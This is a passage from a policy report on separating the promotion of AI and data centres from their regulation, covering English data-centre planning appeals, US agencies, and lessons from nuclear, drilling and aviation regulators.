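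In MHCLG's *Appeal made by Affinius Capital LLC* (2024), dated 6 December, the planning minister Matthew Pennycook granted permission on Rayner's behalf. Under the policy of the time, a developer had to show "very special circumstances" to build like this in the Green Belt. Pennycook gave substantial weight to the harm to the Green Belt and great weight to the harm to a listed building. Computer Weekly's *Government review of denied datacentre builds sees Iver project get green light* reported that he gave significant weight to each factor in favour: the need for data centres, investment and jobs, fewer lorry journeys, benefits to heritage and the reuse of developed land. He also thought the site was in an "optimal location" with few clear alternatives around Slough, according to the Maidenhead Advertiser (2024). Hatfield had reached the same overall conclusion.

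Six days later, the government published a new National Planning Policy Framework, which introduced the "grey belt". This is Green Belt land that does not strongly help to stop cities sprawling, keep towns apart or protect historic towns. A developer can build on it without having to show very special circumstances if the scheme serves an unmet need, is in a sustainable location and would not fundamentally undermine the rest of the Green Belt.

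### Abbots Langley and Woodlands Park

The new policy helped to decide the next two cases. At Abbots Langley, Greystoke Land proposed two buildings of up to 20 metres on open land, with a country park. Three Rivers council refused permission because of the effect on the landscape and because Greystoke had not shown very special circumstances, Construction Management reported. Hatfield, who also held this inquiry, advised that the site was grey belt. Another minister, Baroness Taylor, agreed and granted permission in May 2025 in MHCLG's *Appeal made by Greystoke Land Ltd* (2025).

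The council had wanted to assess its own grey belt land first, but the inspector noted that national policy allows the decision-maker to determine during an appeal whether land is grey belt. Mike Pocock, a planning specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, thought ministers would very likely have refused the scheme under the ordinary Green Belt rules. The council still thought the decision was wrong, but a court could only have considered legal errors. According to MyNewsMag, the council did not go to court because it saw no such error by the inspector or the minister.

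Ministers decided two data centre appeals at Woodlands Park, a former landfill site, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In October 2023 a Conservative minister followed an inspector's advice and refused a data centre of 163,000 square metres and 147 megawatts (MW). According to the law firm CMS, the minister concluded that the arguments for it did not amount to very special circumstances. Greystoke then sought permission for a smaller centre of 72,000 square metres and 90 MW. Buckinghamshire refused it, but in July 2025 Rayner followed an inspector's advice and approved it. In its decision letter, MHCLG accepted that the 2023 refusal was relevant.

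Rayner treated the site as grey belt and gave no weight to Green Belt harm, according to Jones Day's *Data Centres One of the Winners as the English Planning System Adapts* (2025). Pegasus Group, a consultancy that worked for Greystoke, reported that she gave substantial weight to permanent jobs and significant weight to need and the lack of alternative sites. The new scheme was less than half the size of the old one, so the change of policy may not fully explain the decision. But a government that wants more data centres can change the policy that inspectors apply instead of overruling them.

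### Manor Farm

The Manor Farm decision is the most recent and most cautious of the four. Slough council had not decided the application in time, so the developer appealed. The minister recovered the appeal in August 2025, and another inspector, David Rose, held an eight-day inquiry that October. Pennycook approved the scheme in June 2026 (MHCLG, *Appeal made by Manor Farm Propco Limited*, 2026).

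Rose and the minister agreed that the Slough area needed another 1,259 MW of data centre capacity and had no alternative site for this scheme. They also agreed that Heathrow airport's possible use of the land for freight counted for little, because no planning policy protected the land for that purpose. But the minister rated several benefits lower than Rose had:

- Rose gave very substantial weight to need. The minister gave it significant weight.
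- Rose gave substantial weight to economic benefits. The minister reduced this to significant, partly because he had already counted need.
- Rose gave limited weight to social benefits. The minister gave them none, again to avoid counting need twice.
- Rose gave significant weight to the scheme's contribution to tackling climate change. The minister reduced this to moderate because the data centre would use so much energy.

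A minister determined to help the developer had no reason to make these changes. However, the government lost little by making them, since the approval did not depend on the higher weights, and a restrained letter may be easier to defend in court.

AI policy played only a small part in the minister's reasoning on need. He relied on the growth of cloud computing and the demand for larger data centres, and cited the framework's general instruction to give significant weight to economic growth. The framework's newer requirement to give national need substantial weight, described by Clark and colleagues, leaves a future decision-maker less free to be as restrained as Pennycook was.

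The table includes the 2023 refusal for comparison.

| Site | Decision | Inspector's advice | Minister's decision | Green Belt policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodlands Park, larger scheme | October 2023 | Refuse | Refused | No very special circumstances |
| Court Lane | December 2024 | Approve | Approved | Very special circumstances |
| Abbots Langley | May 2025 | Approve | Approved | Grey belt |
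| Woodlands Park, smaller scheme | July 2025 | Approve | Approved | Grey belt |
| Manor Farm | June 2026 | Approve | Approved | Grey belt |

### The court challenge at Iver

In August 2025, the campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan announced a legal challenge to the second Woodlands Park decision. The challenge was about environmental assessment, not bias. The minister had decided at screening, a preliminary check, that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment.

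According to WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026), they argued that the project should have had a full assessment and that the minister had ignored relevant matters, including the project's demand for water and electricity. They also argued that she had credited it with climate benefits although the promised renewable energy would cover only a fraction of the power it used.

In January 2026 the government conceded the first argument, admitting a "serious logical error". The screening decision had assumed that the developer would take certain measures to limit the damage, such as using low-carbon energy, but the permission did not require the developer to take all of them. The government made no admissions on the other arguments, including whether screening should cover the emissions from running the computers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review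 over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*.

The government's concession did not end the case, because Greystoke continued to defend its permission. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that the High Court allowed the challenge to proceed on all grounds. In April 2026 Greystoke settled by agreeing to make the environmental measures binding in a contract with the council, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026).

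The government had said that a court should quash the permission, but neither campaign group reported that a court had done so. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) acknowledged that residents still faced a data centre they did not want. Both groups called the outcome a precedent, but it is not a legal precedent because no judge ruled on their arguments. Other developers will probably still take note.

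The ministry at least became more careful. At Manor Farm, the developer sent in a new technical note on environmental effects in February 2026, a month after the concession. The ministry screened the project again and twice invited the parties to comment. It again decided that the project did not need a full assessment, and nobody responded. In July, Tritax Big Box, the property company behind the scheme, announced in *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre* that the six-week period for judicial review had ended successfully.

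Scotland went further in September 2026, when its ministers required a full assessment for every new data centre above 50 MW, including those already in the planning system, according to Mondaq's *New Direction For Data Centres In Scotland*. A fixed rule like this helps where the government promotes data centres, because no minister has to judge whether a favoured project can skip the assessment.

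The Iver case is weak evidence of bias. The mistake helped the developer, and an official eager to approve might be quick to believe a promise about green energy, but a careless official with no view on AI could have made the same mistake. A co-chair of the Iver Heath Residents' Association complained of a land-grab "cheered on by the Government". A legal claim of bias would have required evidence about this particular decision, such as the private messages and convenient timing in the Westferry case.

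### What agreement with inspectors can show

Ministers followed the inspector's recommendation on the outcome in all five decisions in the table, but the sample is too small to say much about ministers in general. If ministers overruled inspectors in one case in five, and each case was independent, the chance of five agreements in a row would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if they overruled inspectors 45% of the time, the chance would be about 5%. The count leaves out mixed developments, such as the one near Brick Lane.

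A bigger sample would make the rate of disagreement more precise, but it would still be a poor measure of partiality because ministers choose which appeals to take over. If they took over only appeals that inspectors were likely to approve, they would almost never disagree with the inspectors and would change few outcomes. If they took over mostly appeals that inspectors were likely to refuse, a high rate of disagreement might reflect that choice more than how they treated each case.

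Inspectors also have to apply the minister's policies, so a biased policy would produce biased recommendations, and the minister could accept all of them. At Abbots Langley and Woodlands Park, the inspector and the minister agreed on the grey belt because both applied a rule that the minister's government had written a few months earlier.

The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. A minister who overruled inspectors ten times would look partial if every decision approved a data centre, but not if five approved one and five refused one. In other kinds of case, ministers have overruled inspectors in both directions, approving the Westferry homes and refusing Marks & Spencer's plans for its London store. A single disagreement can be proper, since a minister may think that an inspector has undervalued jobs or landscape, and under *Alconbury* that kind of judgement is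 the reason for having a minister decide.

A better test would compare similar appeals that ministers did and did not take over, before and after the government adopted its data centre targets. It would also record when ministers stepped in. At Court Lane, Rayner took over the appeal after the inquiry had finished, when the parties could no longer shape their evidence for a political decision-maker. She may have wanted to review large schemes on taking office, as a new minister reasonably might. Because the inspector then recommended approval, nobody can tell whether Rayner would have accepted a recommendation to refuse.

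### The national infrastructure route

Since 8 January 2026, data centre developers who want to bypass the council have been able to ask the planning minister to declare their project nationally significant under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008. The minister considers factors such as the project's size and economic impact, but no fixed threshold applies. If the minister agrees, the developer applies to the Planning Inspectorate, which examines the project and makes a recommendation to the minister, who then decides. The examination typically takes six months, according to *Planning Data Centres In The UK* (Brown, 2026). The permission can also cover related works such as access roads.

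The examiner has much the same role as the inspector in a recovered appeal, but there is no council decision to overturn, because the council can only submit its views like other interested parties. The developer also gives up the right to appeal on the merits, which it would have after a council's refusal. If a minister refuses, it can only ask for judicial review. Developers evidently think the exchange is worthwhile when ministers want more data centres.

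By early December 2026 the ministry had published section 35 directions for at least four data centre campuses. The first, MHCLG's *Data Centre Campus, Wapseys Wood, Buckinghamshire* (2026), came in March, followed by directions for sites in Bedfordshire and Dartford in the summer and one for Norfolk on 4 December. The directions do not grant permission to build. The SDC M40 Campus, the first data centre to use the route, was still at the pre-application publicity stage in the autumn, according to Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 69*. Nobody yet knows how often ministers will follow the examiners' advice.

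The promoting body is writing the policy for these decisions, so it will have more influence on them than it had on the recovered appeals. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) will guide the examiners and the planning minister. The department, which took over this work from DSIT, asks people to send comments to its "Data Centre Growth Policy Team".

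The draft statement proposes a "presumption of consent". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this means that once a developer has met the conditions, ministers would be unlikely to refuse a project over its remaining harms except in exceptional circumstances. The firm adds that the statement could also influence ordinary planning applications, although it is not binding on them.

The Planning Act lets ministers disregard objections that are really about the merits of a national policy statement, so someone who doubts that the country needs so many data centres has to argue the point before the policy is final. The public can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027. A committee of MPs from seven select committees has begun to examine it, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

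Parliamentary scrutiny makes this a fairer way to promote data centres than private pressure on the planning minister. It also leaves the choice about national need to people who answer to voters, as Lord Hoffmann thought right. But a strong presumption could leave little to decide at the examination. If the final version keeps the exception for exceptional circumstances without explaining it, residents will struggle to know what evidence could still defeat a project.

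### The US Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also has a conflict, because it promotes AI and regulates the gas turbines that many data centres use for power. It enforces the Clean Air Act, under which a large new gas plant needs a permit before construction. In February 2025 its administrator, Lee Zeldin, made turning the United States into the "Artificial Intelligence capital of the world" one of the agency's five priorities. That September the EPA announced plans to let companies start building the parts of a site that emit no pollution before they have an air permit.

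State and local agencies issue most of these permits under programmes that the EPA has approved, while the EPA issues them directly in some places, including much tribal land. The permitting agency has less freedom than an English minister. It cannot allow a plant to breach national air quality standards on the grounds that the country needs more computing power, but it has some discretion over pollution controls. In areas that meet the standards, a major plant must use the "best available control technology", which the agency chooses case by case after considering energy, environmental and economic effects. An agency that was keen on data centres might accept too readily that a cleaner option would cost too much.

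Neighbours have a better way to appeal against an EPA permit than the residents of Iver had against a planning minister's decision. Anyone who commented on the draft permit can appeal within 30 days to the Environmental Appeals Board, which can correct clear mistakes of fact as well as law. A new plant generally has no valid permit until the appeal is over. But the board is part of the EPA, and the EPA's administrator appoints its judges. After the board rules, neighbours can take the case to a federal appeals court.

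When a state issues the construction permit, appeals normally go to a state board or court, outside the EPA's control. The EPA's conflict is greater for the operating permits that large plants also need. It has 45 days to object to an operating permit that a state proposes to issue. If it does not, members of the public have another 60 days to petition the administrator to object, and can go to a federal appeals court if he refuses. A neighbour worried about a data centre's turbines would therefore be asking the official who set the AI goal to object to the data centre's permit.

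## Did separating promoters from regulators work in other industries?

Separating promoters from regulators gave regulators a clearer job, but it did not reliably make them stricter or more competent. The United States split the two roles in nuclear power in the 1970s and in offshore drilling after 2010, and Japan split them in nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster. In aviation, Congress removed promotion from the US regulator's main duties but left the agency otherwise intact. Japan offers the best evidence that a split can change a regulator's decisions. The American cases suggest that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry may still go easy on it.

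### The Fermi reactor permit

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged private nuclear power and licensed reactors. Its first contested case was about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company applied to build it in January 1956. The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety was noncommittal at best about the reactor's safety, but in August the AEC issued a provisional construction permit without a public hearing. That summer a Michigan senator, Pat McNamara, complained that the company was getting "aid and comfort" from the AEC, according to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2016).

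Three trade unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the AEC kept it in force in 1959. It found reasonable assurance, for the purposes of construction, that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. But it admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It promised to apply a stricter test before letting the company operate the reactor. The unions feared that by then the company would have spent so much that the AEC would feel obliged to approve operation.

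The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC could not lawfully take the investment into account later. The unions could contest the operating licence and then go to court. Brennan refused to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers, much as the court later presumed in *Withrow* that the medical board's members were honest.

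Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". Separating promotion from licensing would not have answered his objection, because it would also apply to a regulator that doesn't promote the industry. The better remedy is to settle the safety question before construction starts. The same objection applies to the US Environmental Protection Agency's plan to let companies start building parts of a site before they have an air permit.

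The AEC licensed Fermi 1 to operate in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and some of the fuel melted, but no significant amount of radiation escaped the plant. The accident shows that the unions' worries about the design were reasonable, though it does not show that the AEC gave in to the momentum Douglas described.

### The 1974 division and its results

Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had argued for years that its safety programmes were too weak and that its roles as promoter and regulator conflicted. No single disaster led to its break-up. Under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE). The NRC has five commissioners with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong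 to one party.

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work and staff, and the statute that created it did not quickly change the staff's habits. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new agency, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

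The NRC tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island, and no American commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since. But it still sometimes deferred to companies. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to check for cracks, then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a large hole almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

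Others complain that the NRC is too cautious. A regulator whose only mission is safety gets blamed for accidents, but seldom for reactors that are never built. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) notes that the agency grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. Ed Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, instead blames the shortage of new plants on cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. The split alone doesn't show who is right, because all these conditions changed during the same decades.

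### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Article 8(2) of the *Convention on nuclear safety*, a 1994 international treaty, should have discouraged this. It requires "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

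Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but not necessarily to place them in different ministries. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, effectively independent of the energy promoters in its ministry, although the team suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer. No international court routinely enforces Article 8(2). Governments mainly review one another's reports, so a country can satisfy its peers with an arrangement that works badly.

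In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that the operator, Tokyo Electric, and the regulators had known a large tsunami could cut the plant's power but had not fixed the weakness. The company had also used its greater expertise to resist or delay new rules. The placement of NISA, a nuclear regulator, in the industry ministry was therefore only part of the problem.

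In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five members, with parliament's consent, for fixed terms. The authority is attached to the environment ministry for administrative purposes but makes its own decisions. A "no-return rule" bars its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, which reduces the kind of career pressure that the English High Court tolerated in the Holocaust memorial case.

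The new authority set stricter standards in 2013 and made every reactor meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the new standards and followed years of argument with the owner. Refusing a valuable project on technical grounds is better evidence of a regulator's independence than its formal structure.

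The industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, still put pressure on the authority. In 2022, officials from the two bodies held undisclosed meetings about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The authority approved the change in 2023 by four votes to one, and the dissenter objected that no new scientific or technical finding justified it.

The authority still depends on companies for information. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted it might have selected earthquake data improperly in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant. The authority had started investigating because of a tip-off, not its own review.

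### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

From 1982, the US Minerals Management Service leased offshore land to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. Within weeks the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency to be broken up. A revenue office opened that October, and separate leasing and safety bureaus followed a year later. All three stayed in the Interior Department, so one secretary still oversaw both promotion and safety.

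In *Structured to Fail?*, a study of regulators with several missions, Carrigan (2012) doubts the usual explanation for the disaster, which is that the agency had a reason to regulate lightly because more drilling brought in more revenue. The revenue staff worked mainly near Denver and the offshore staff largely in Louisiana, with different skills and few shared systems. Congress mostly criticised the agency for collecting revenue badly, but if managers had sacrificed safety for revenue, they would probably have collected it well.

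Critics also pointed out that the agency could cover part of its budget from rent on oil leases. But companies paid this rent only until a lease began producing oil, so it gave officials a reason to delay drilling rather than speed it up. Congress also fixed in advance how much of the rent the agency could spend.

The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss, because the leasing and safety staff worked closely together. Carrigan attributes their priorities mainly to politics, since from the mid-1990s presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. A separate safety bureau would have answered to many of the same politicians. Carrigan does not conclude that the agency regulated well, and accepts that the small number of spills before 2010 may have hidden a growing danger.

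The break-up also had drawbacks. Two agencies had shared the management of offshore leases before 1982, and a congressional committee blamed that division for neglect, duplication and disputes over authority. The 2010 reform risked bringing those problems back. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

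Reorganising the agency also could not change the inspectors' friendships in the industry. An official investigation of its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, found that staff had accepted meals and hunting trips from drilling companies. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had known the people they inspected all their lives.

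### Aviation: a new mandate and more delegation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote civil aviation and keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Officials had assured the public that the airline was safe, but the FAA grounded it the next month. In October Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main statutory duties.

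The change was small. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they were responding to public perceptions of a conflict and did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. Under another part of the statute, the agency must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint programme of the FAA and industry. The team's work in sharing accident data and agreeing on precautions is a more plausible cause than the new wording, which can hardly explain the drop. This suggests that close contact with an industry can help a regulator.

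Close contact worked much less well when the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX. For decades, the FAA had used manufacturers' employees to check designs because it could not hire enough engineers of its own. In 2005, it adopted a system that let approved companies choose those employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who were acting for the FAA. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees and banned companies from interfering with their work.

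Removing the FAA's promotional duty did little to reduce its dependence on Boeing, because it needed Boeing's engineers, who often understood an aircraft better than its own staff did. A stricter mandate would not have made up for the agency's shortage of experts.

### Carrigan's study of 144 agencies

Individual disasters cannot show whether regulators with other jobs generally do worse. Carrigan tested this using White House budget office scores from 2002 to 2008, which rated how well federal programmes met their goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, covering 144 agencies.

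| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the other 106 taken together, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 points. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and either the agency's political leaning or its department. This gap is about a fifth of a typical mixed agency's score.

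This supports the common belief that combining roles harms performance, but not the usual explanation that mixed agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work. If they did, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse than their other programmes. The regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2, so the agencies did about equally badly at both. Staff confusion explains part of the gap between mixed agencies and others. In mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), a later article, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse.

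The study is only indirect evidence about promotion. An agency counted as mixed if it had any non-regulatory programme, such as research or grants, whether or not that programme helped the industry it regulated. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. Agencies with conservative leanings also scored higher, perhaps because President George W. Bush's administration awarded the scores. The scores did not measure whether a rule was strict enough. A Cato Institute review accepts that a regulator might score well while raising prices or protecting established companies.

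### Telecoms and electricity regulators

Cross-country studies measure independence more directly, and their results are more encouraging. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006), the study closest to the conflict in AI, examined the fees that new telephone companies paid to use the main operator's network in 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003. Fees were higher where the government owned more of the main operator, which suggests that governments protected their investments at the expense of competitors. The effect was weaker where the regulator was institutionally more independent of the government.

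Two other studies looked at investment in poorer countries:

- Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran, in *An Assessment of Telecommunications Reform in Developing Countries* (2003), studied 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. Privatisation and competition, backed by an independent regulator, went with 8% more telephone lines and 21% higher productivity than partial or no reform.
- Cubbin and Stern, in *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (2006), followed 28 countries from 1980 to 2001. They gave a country points for having a regulatory law, a regulator outside the ministry, funding from licence fees and freedom from civil service pay scales. Countries with more points had more generating capacity per person, even after the authors allowed for privatisation and competition.

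Neither study isolates the effect of independence from ministers. The telecoms estimate is for a package of reforms, and the electricity index gives half its points for money and pay. Governments that create independent regulators may also be better at protecting investors in general. Investors in a power station want a promise that ministers will not cut prices once it is built, and an independent regulator makes that promise more credible. But more phone lines or power stations do not show that an independent body would be better at spotting a dangerous AI model. The studies are more relevant to whether a government that owns part of a company, as the US Commerce Department does with Intel, would treat that company's rivals fairly.

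### Why reforms after disasters are hard to judge

Governments often split an agency just after its worst failure, which makes the reform look better than it is. Suppose an industry has a 2% chance of a major accident each year, whatever the regulator's structure. The chance of 20 years without an accident after a split is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so a reform that did nothing would seem to have worked about two times in three.

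Disasters also lead to many changes at once, so nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from the split. Japan created a new regulator, but it also wrote new standards and shut down its reactors for long periods. Drilling companies had their own reasons to be careful after BP, which had leased the Deepwater Horizon, paid out tens of billions of dollars.

Selection also affects Carrigan's comparison, but it could bias the result in either direction. He argues that if politicians broke up the worst mixed agencies, those left in his data would be the better performers, so his estimate would understate the harm of combining tasks. But governments may also combine tasks when the work is unusually difficult or closely connected. Such agencies might score badly under any structure, in which case his estimate would overstate the harm.

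A fairer test would compare agencies that split with similar ones that did not, tracking both from before the reform. The 1974 split of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is useful because no accident prompted it, but it is only one case, and the Three Mile Island accident followed five years later.

### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

The White House has brought the NRC much closer to the promoters of nuclear power without repealing the 1974 split. In February 2025 President Trump extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies. In May he ordered the NRC to set fixed licensing deadlines, reorganise and rewrite its rules. He also told it to cut its advisory committee on reactor safeguards to the minimum the law requires, according to *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), by the NRC Office of the Inspector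 General. This is the committee that would not vouch for Fermi 1. Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026) reported that Democrats objected in July 2026 to a bill that would scale down the committee's reviews.

The president dismissed Chris Hanson, a Democratic commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in June 2025. Department of Energy (DOE) officials joined a board steering the NRC's reforms. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that three serving officials said anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. If the NRC and the White House cannot agree on a rule, the president decides.

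One dispute concerned how far the NRC should rely on DOE's work. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that a DOE lawyer had wanted the NRC to "rubber-stamp" reactors that DOE or the Pentagon had already approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed simultaneous reviews. The NRC has since adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse data from DOE and Pentagon projects. It says it will still do its own safety reviews, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

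The administration argues that excessive regulation has held nuclear power back. Ho Nieh, the current chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that "independence does not mean isolation" from the country's needs (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). This view has some support. In a 2024 law, Congress told the NRC to speed up licensing. In September 2026 the agency approved construction of a new small reactor after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to Freedom Bunker. But White House control has not always saved time. In February 2026 the White House was still reviewing a fusion power rule that commissioners had been ready to publish the previous May.

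Faster approvals are visible at once, but it is too soon to know whether safety has suffered, because a mistake in a reactor's safety review could stay hidden for years. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, but most of the companies, experts and officials whom the GAO consulted were not worried about its ability to ensure safety. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. GAO (2026) also found that the NRC had carried out none of nine priority recommendations from May 2025.

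AI is one reason for this pressure. Technology companies want new reactors to power their data centres, and some prominent investors close to the president have criticised the NRC. So a government could make an AI licensing body independent and still push electricity regulators to approve projects faster.

### What transfers to AI

The nuclear cases suggest that a new AI licensing body would need staffing rules as well as separate legal status. Officials from a promoting body may bring its outlook with them, as the AEC's staff apparently did. If they expect to return, they also have a reason to avoid offending their old colleagues. A government could adopt Japan's no-return rule for senior staff, but a total ban might be too strict for AI specialists, who are already hard to recruit.

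The strongest practical argument against hastily separating promoters from regulators is that experts are scarce. The NRC has about 2,500 staff, far more than CAISI, the US model-testing centre, could pay for with its small budget. Dividing a small team between promotion and licensing could leave neither group with enough expertise to assess a new model. A government short of specialists could keep one technical team and let separate promotion and licensing officials use its findings, provided that the promoters could not edit them.

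The 737 MAX is the most relevant warning for AI because AI developers, like Boeing, test their own products and know them better than outsiders do. A licensing body will probably have to use some of the developers' results. It could approve the employees who run the most important tests, protect them from pressure and repeat a sample of their work, but it would need its own engineers to know which tests to repeat.

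A regulator separated from ministers could also end up closer to companies. Developers who now volunteer their models for testing might cooperate less with a body that could refuse them a licence, so a government that takes licensing away from a promoting body should give the new body legal power to demand access and documents. The new body's staff would also need limits on accepting gifts from the companies they regulate and on taking jobs with them, because Davis-Besse's owner and the drilling companies in Louisiana got lenient treatment without needing a minister's help.

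Data centres fit these precedents better than models do. Like reactors, they are expensive, stay in one place and are hard to refuse once built. A developer can change a model after a few weeks, and the main danger may come from its users. A regulator that spends years examining one fixed design, as the NRC has often done, would be too slow to license models. AI also has no long record of comparable accidents to use in judging whether a new regulator was making anyone safer.

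## When is a separate appeal body needed?

A government that does not want to create a new regulator can leave the first decision with a ministry and let a body outside the ministry hear appeals. The law seldom requires a new body for this, because an ordinary court usually counts as independent. A separate appeal body is most useful when a dispute depends on technical facts that a court would not examine.

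### What the law requires

EU telecoms law comes closest to requiring a merits appeal. Under Article 31 of the European Electronic Communications Code, any user or telecoms company affected by an authority's decision can appeal to a body that is independent of the parties and free from "political pressure". The body, which may be a court, must have suitable expertise and take due account of the merits of the case. If it is not a court, it must give written reasons, and a court must be able to review its decisions.

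An appeal body can take due account of the merits without deciding the case afresh. In 2017, under an earlier directive with similar wording, Britain replaced full merits appeals in telecoms with appeals based on judicial review principles. Article 31 covers only telecoms networks, services and related facilities, so a developer that loses a model licence could not use it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the code with a new regulation, described in the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act*. The proposal keeps a right of appeal, according to Global Law Experts.

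The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers many more industries but requires less. Under Article VI:2 (WTO, *Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, 1995), each member country must provide prompt review of administrative decisions affecting trade in services when an affected supplier asks. The reviewer can belong to the agency that made the decision, as long as the review is in fact "objective and impartial". A country need not set up a tribunal that would conflict with its constitution or legal system.

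Selling access to an AI model over the internet is probably a service, and WTO judges have interpreted "affecting" broadly, as a training course by the UN trade body UNCTAD explains. Chips are goods, so other trade rules mainly govern their export, although GATS can also apply if a measure affects a related service. The US Commerce Department could argue that an appeal to its own Under Secretary satisfies Article VI:2. A developer could reply that an official who may take private advice from anyone, including whoever ordered the ban, cannot provide an objective review. But only governments can bring WTO cases, and the accused government could invoke an exception for action it considers necessary to protect essential security interests in a war or other international emergency.

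Some trade agreements are stricter. Article 27.4 of CETA, the agreement between the EU and Canada, requires review tribunals to be independent of the enforcing agency and to have no "substantial interest in the outcome", according to Lewik's *Article 274 review and appeal CETA*. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* notes that newer WTO rules on services require authorities to decide independently of the companies that supply those services. This protects against capture by industry but not interference by ministers.

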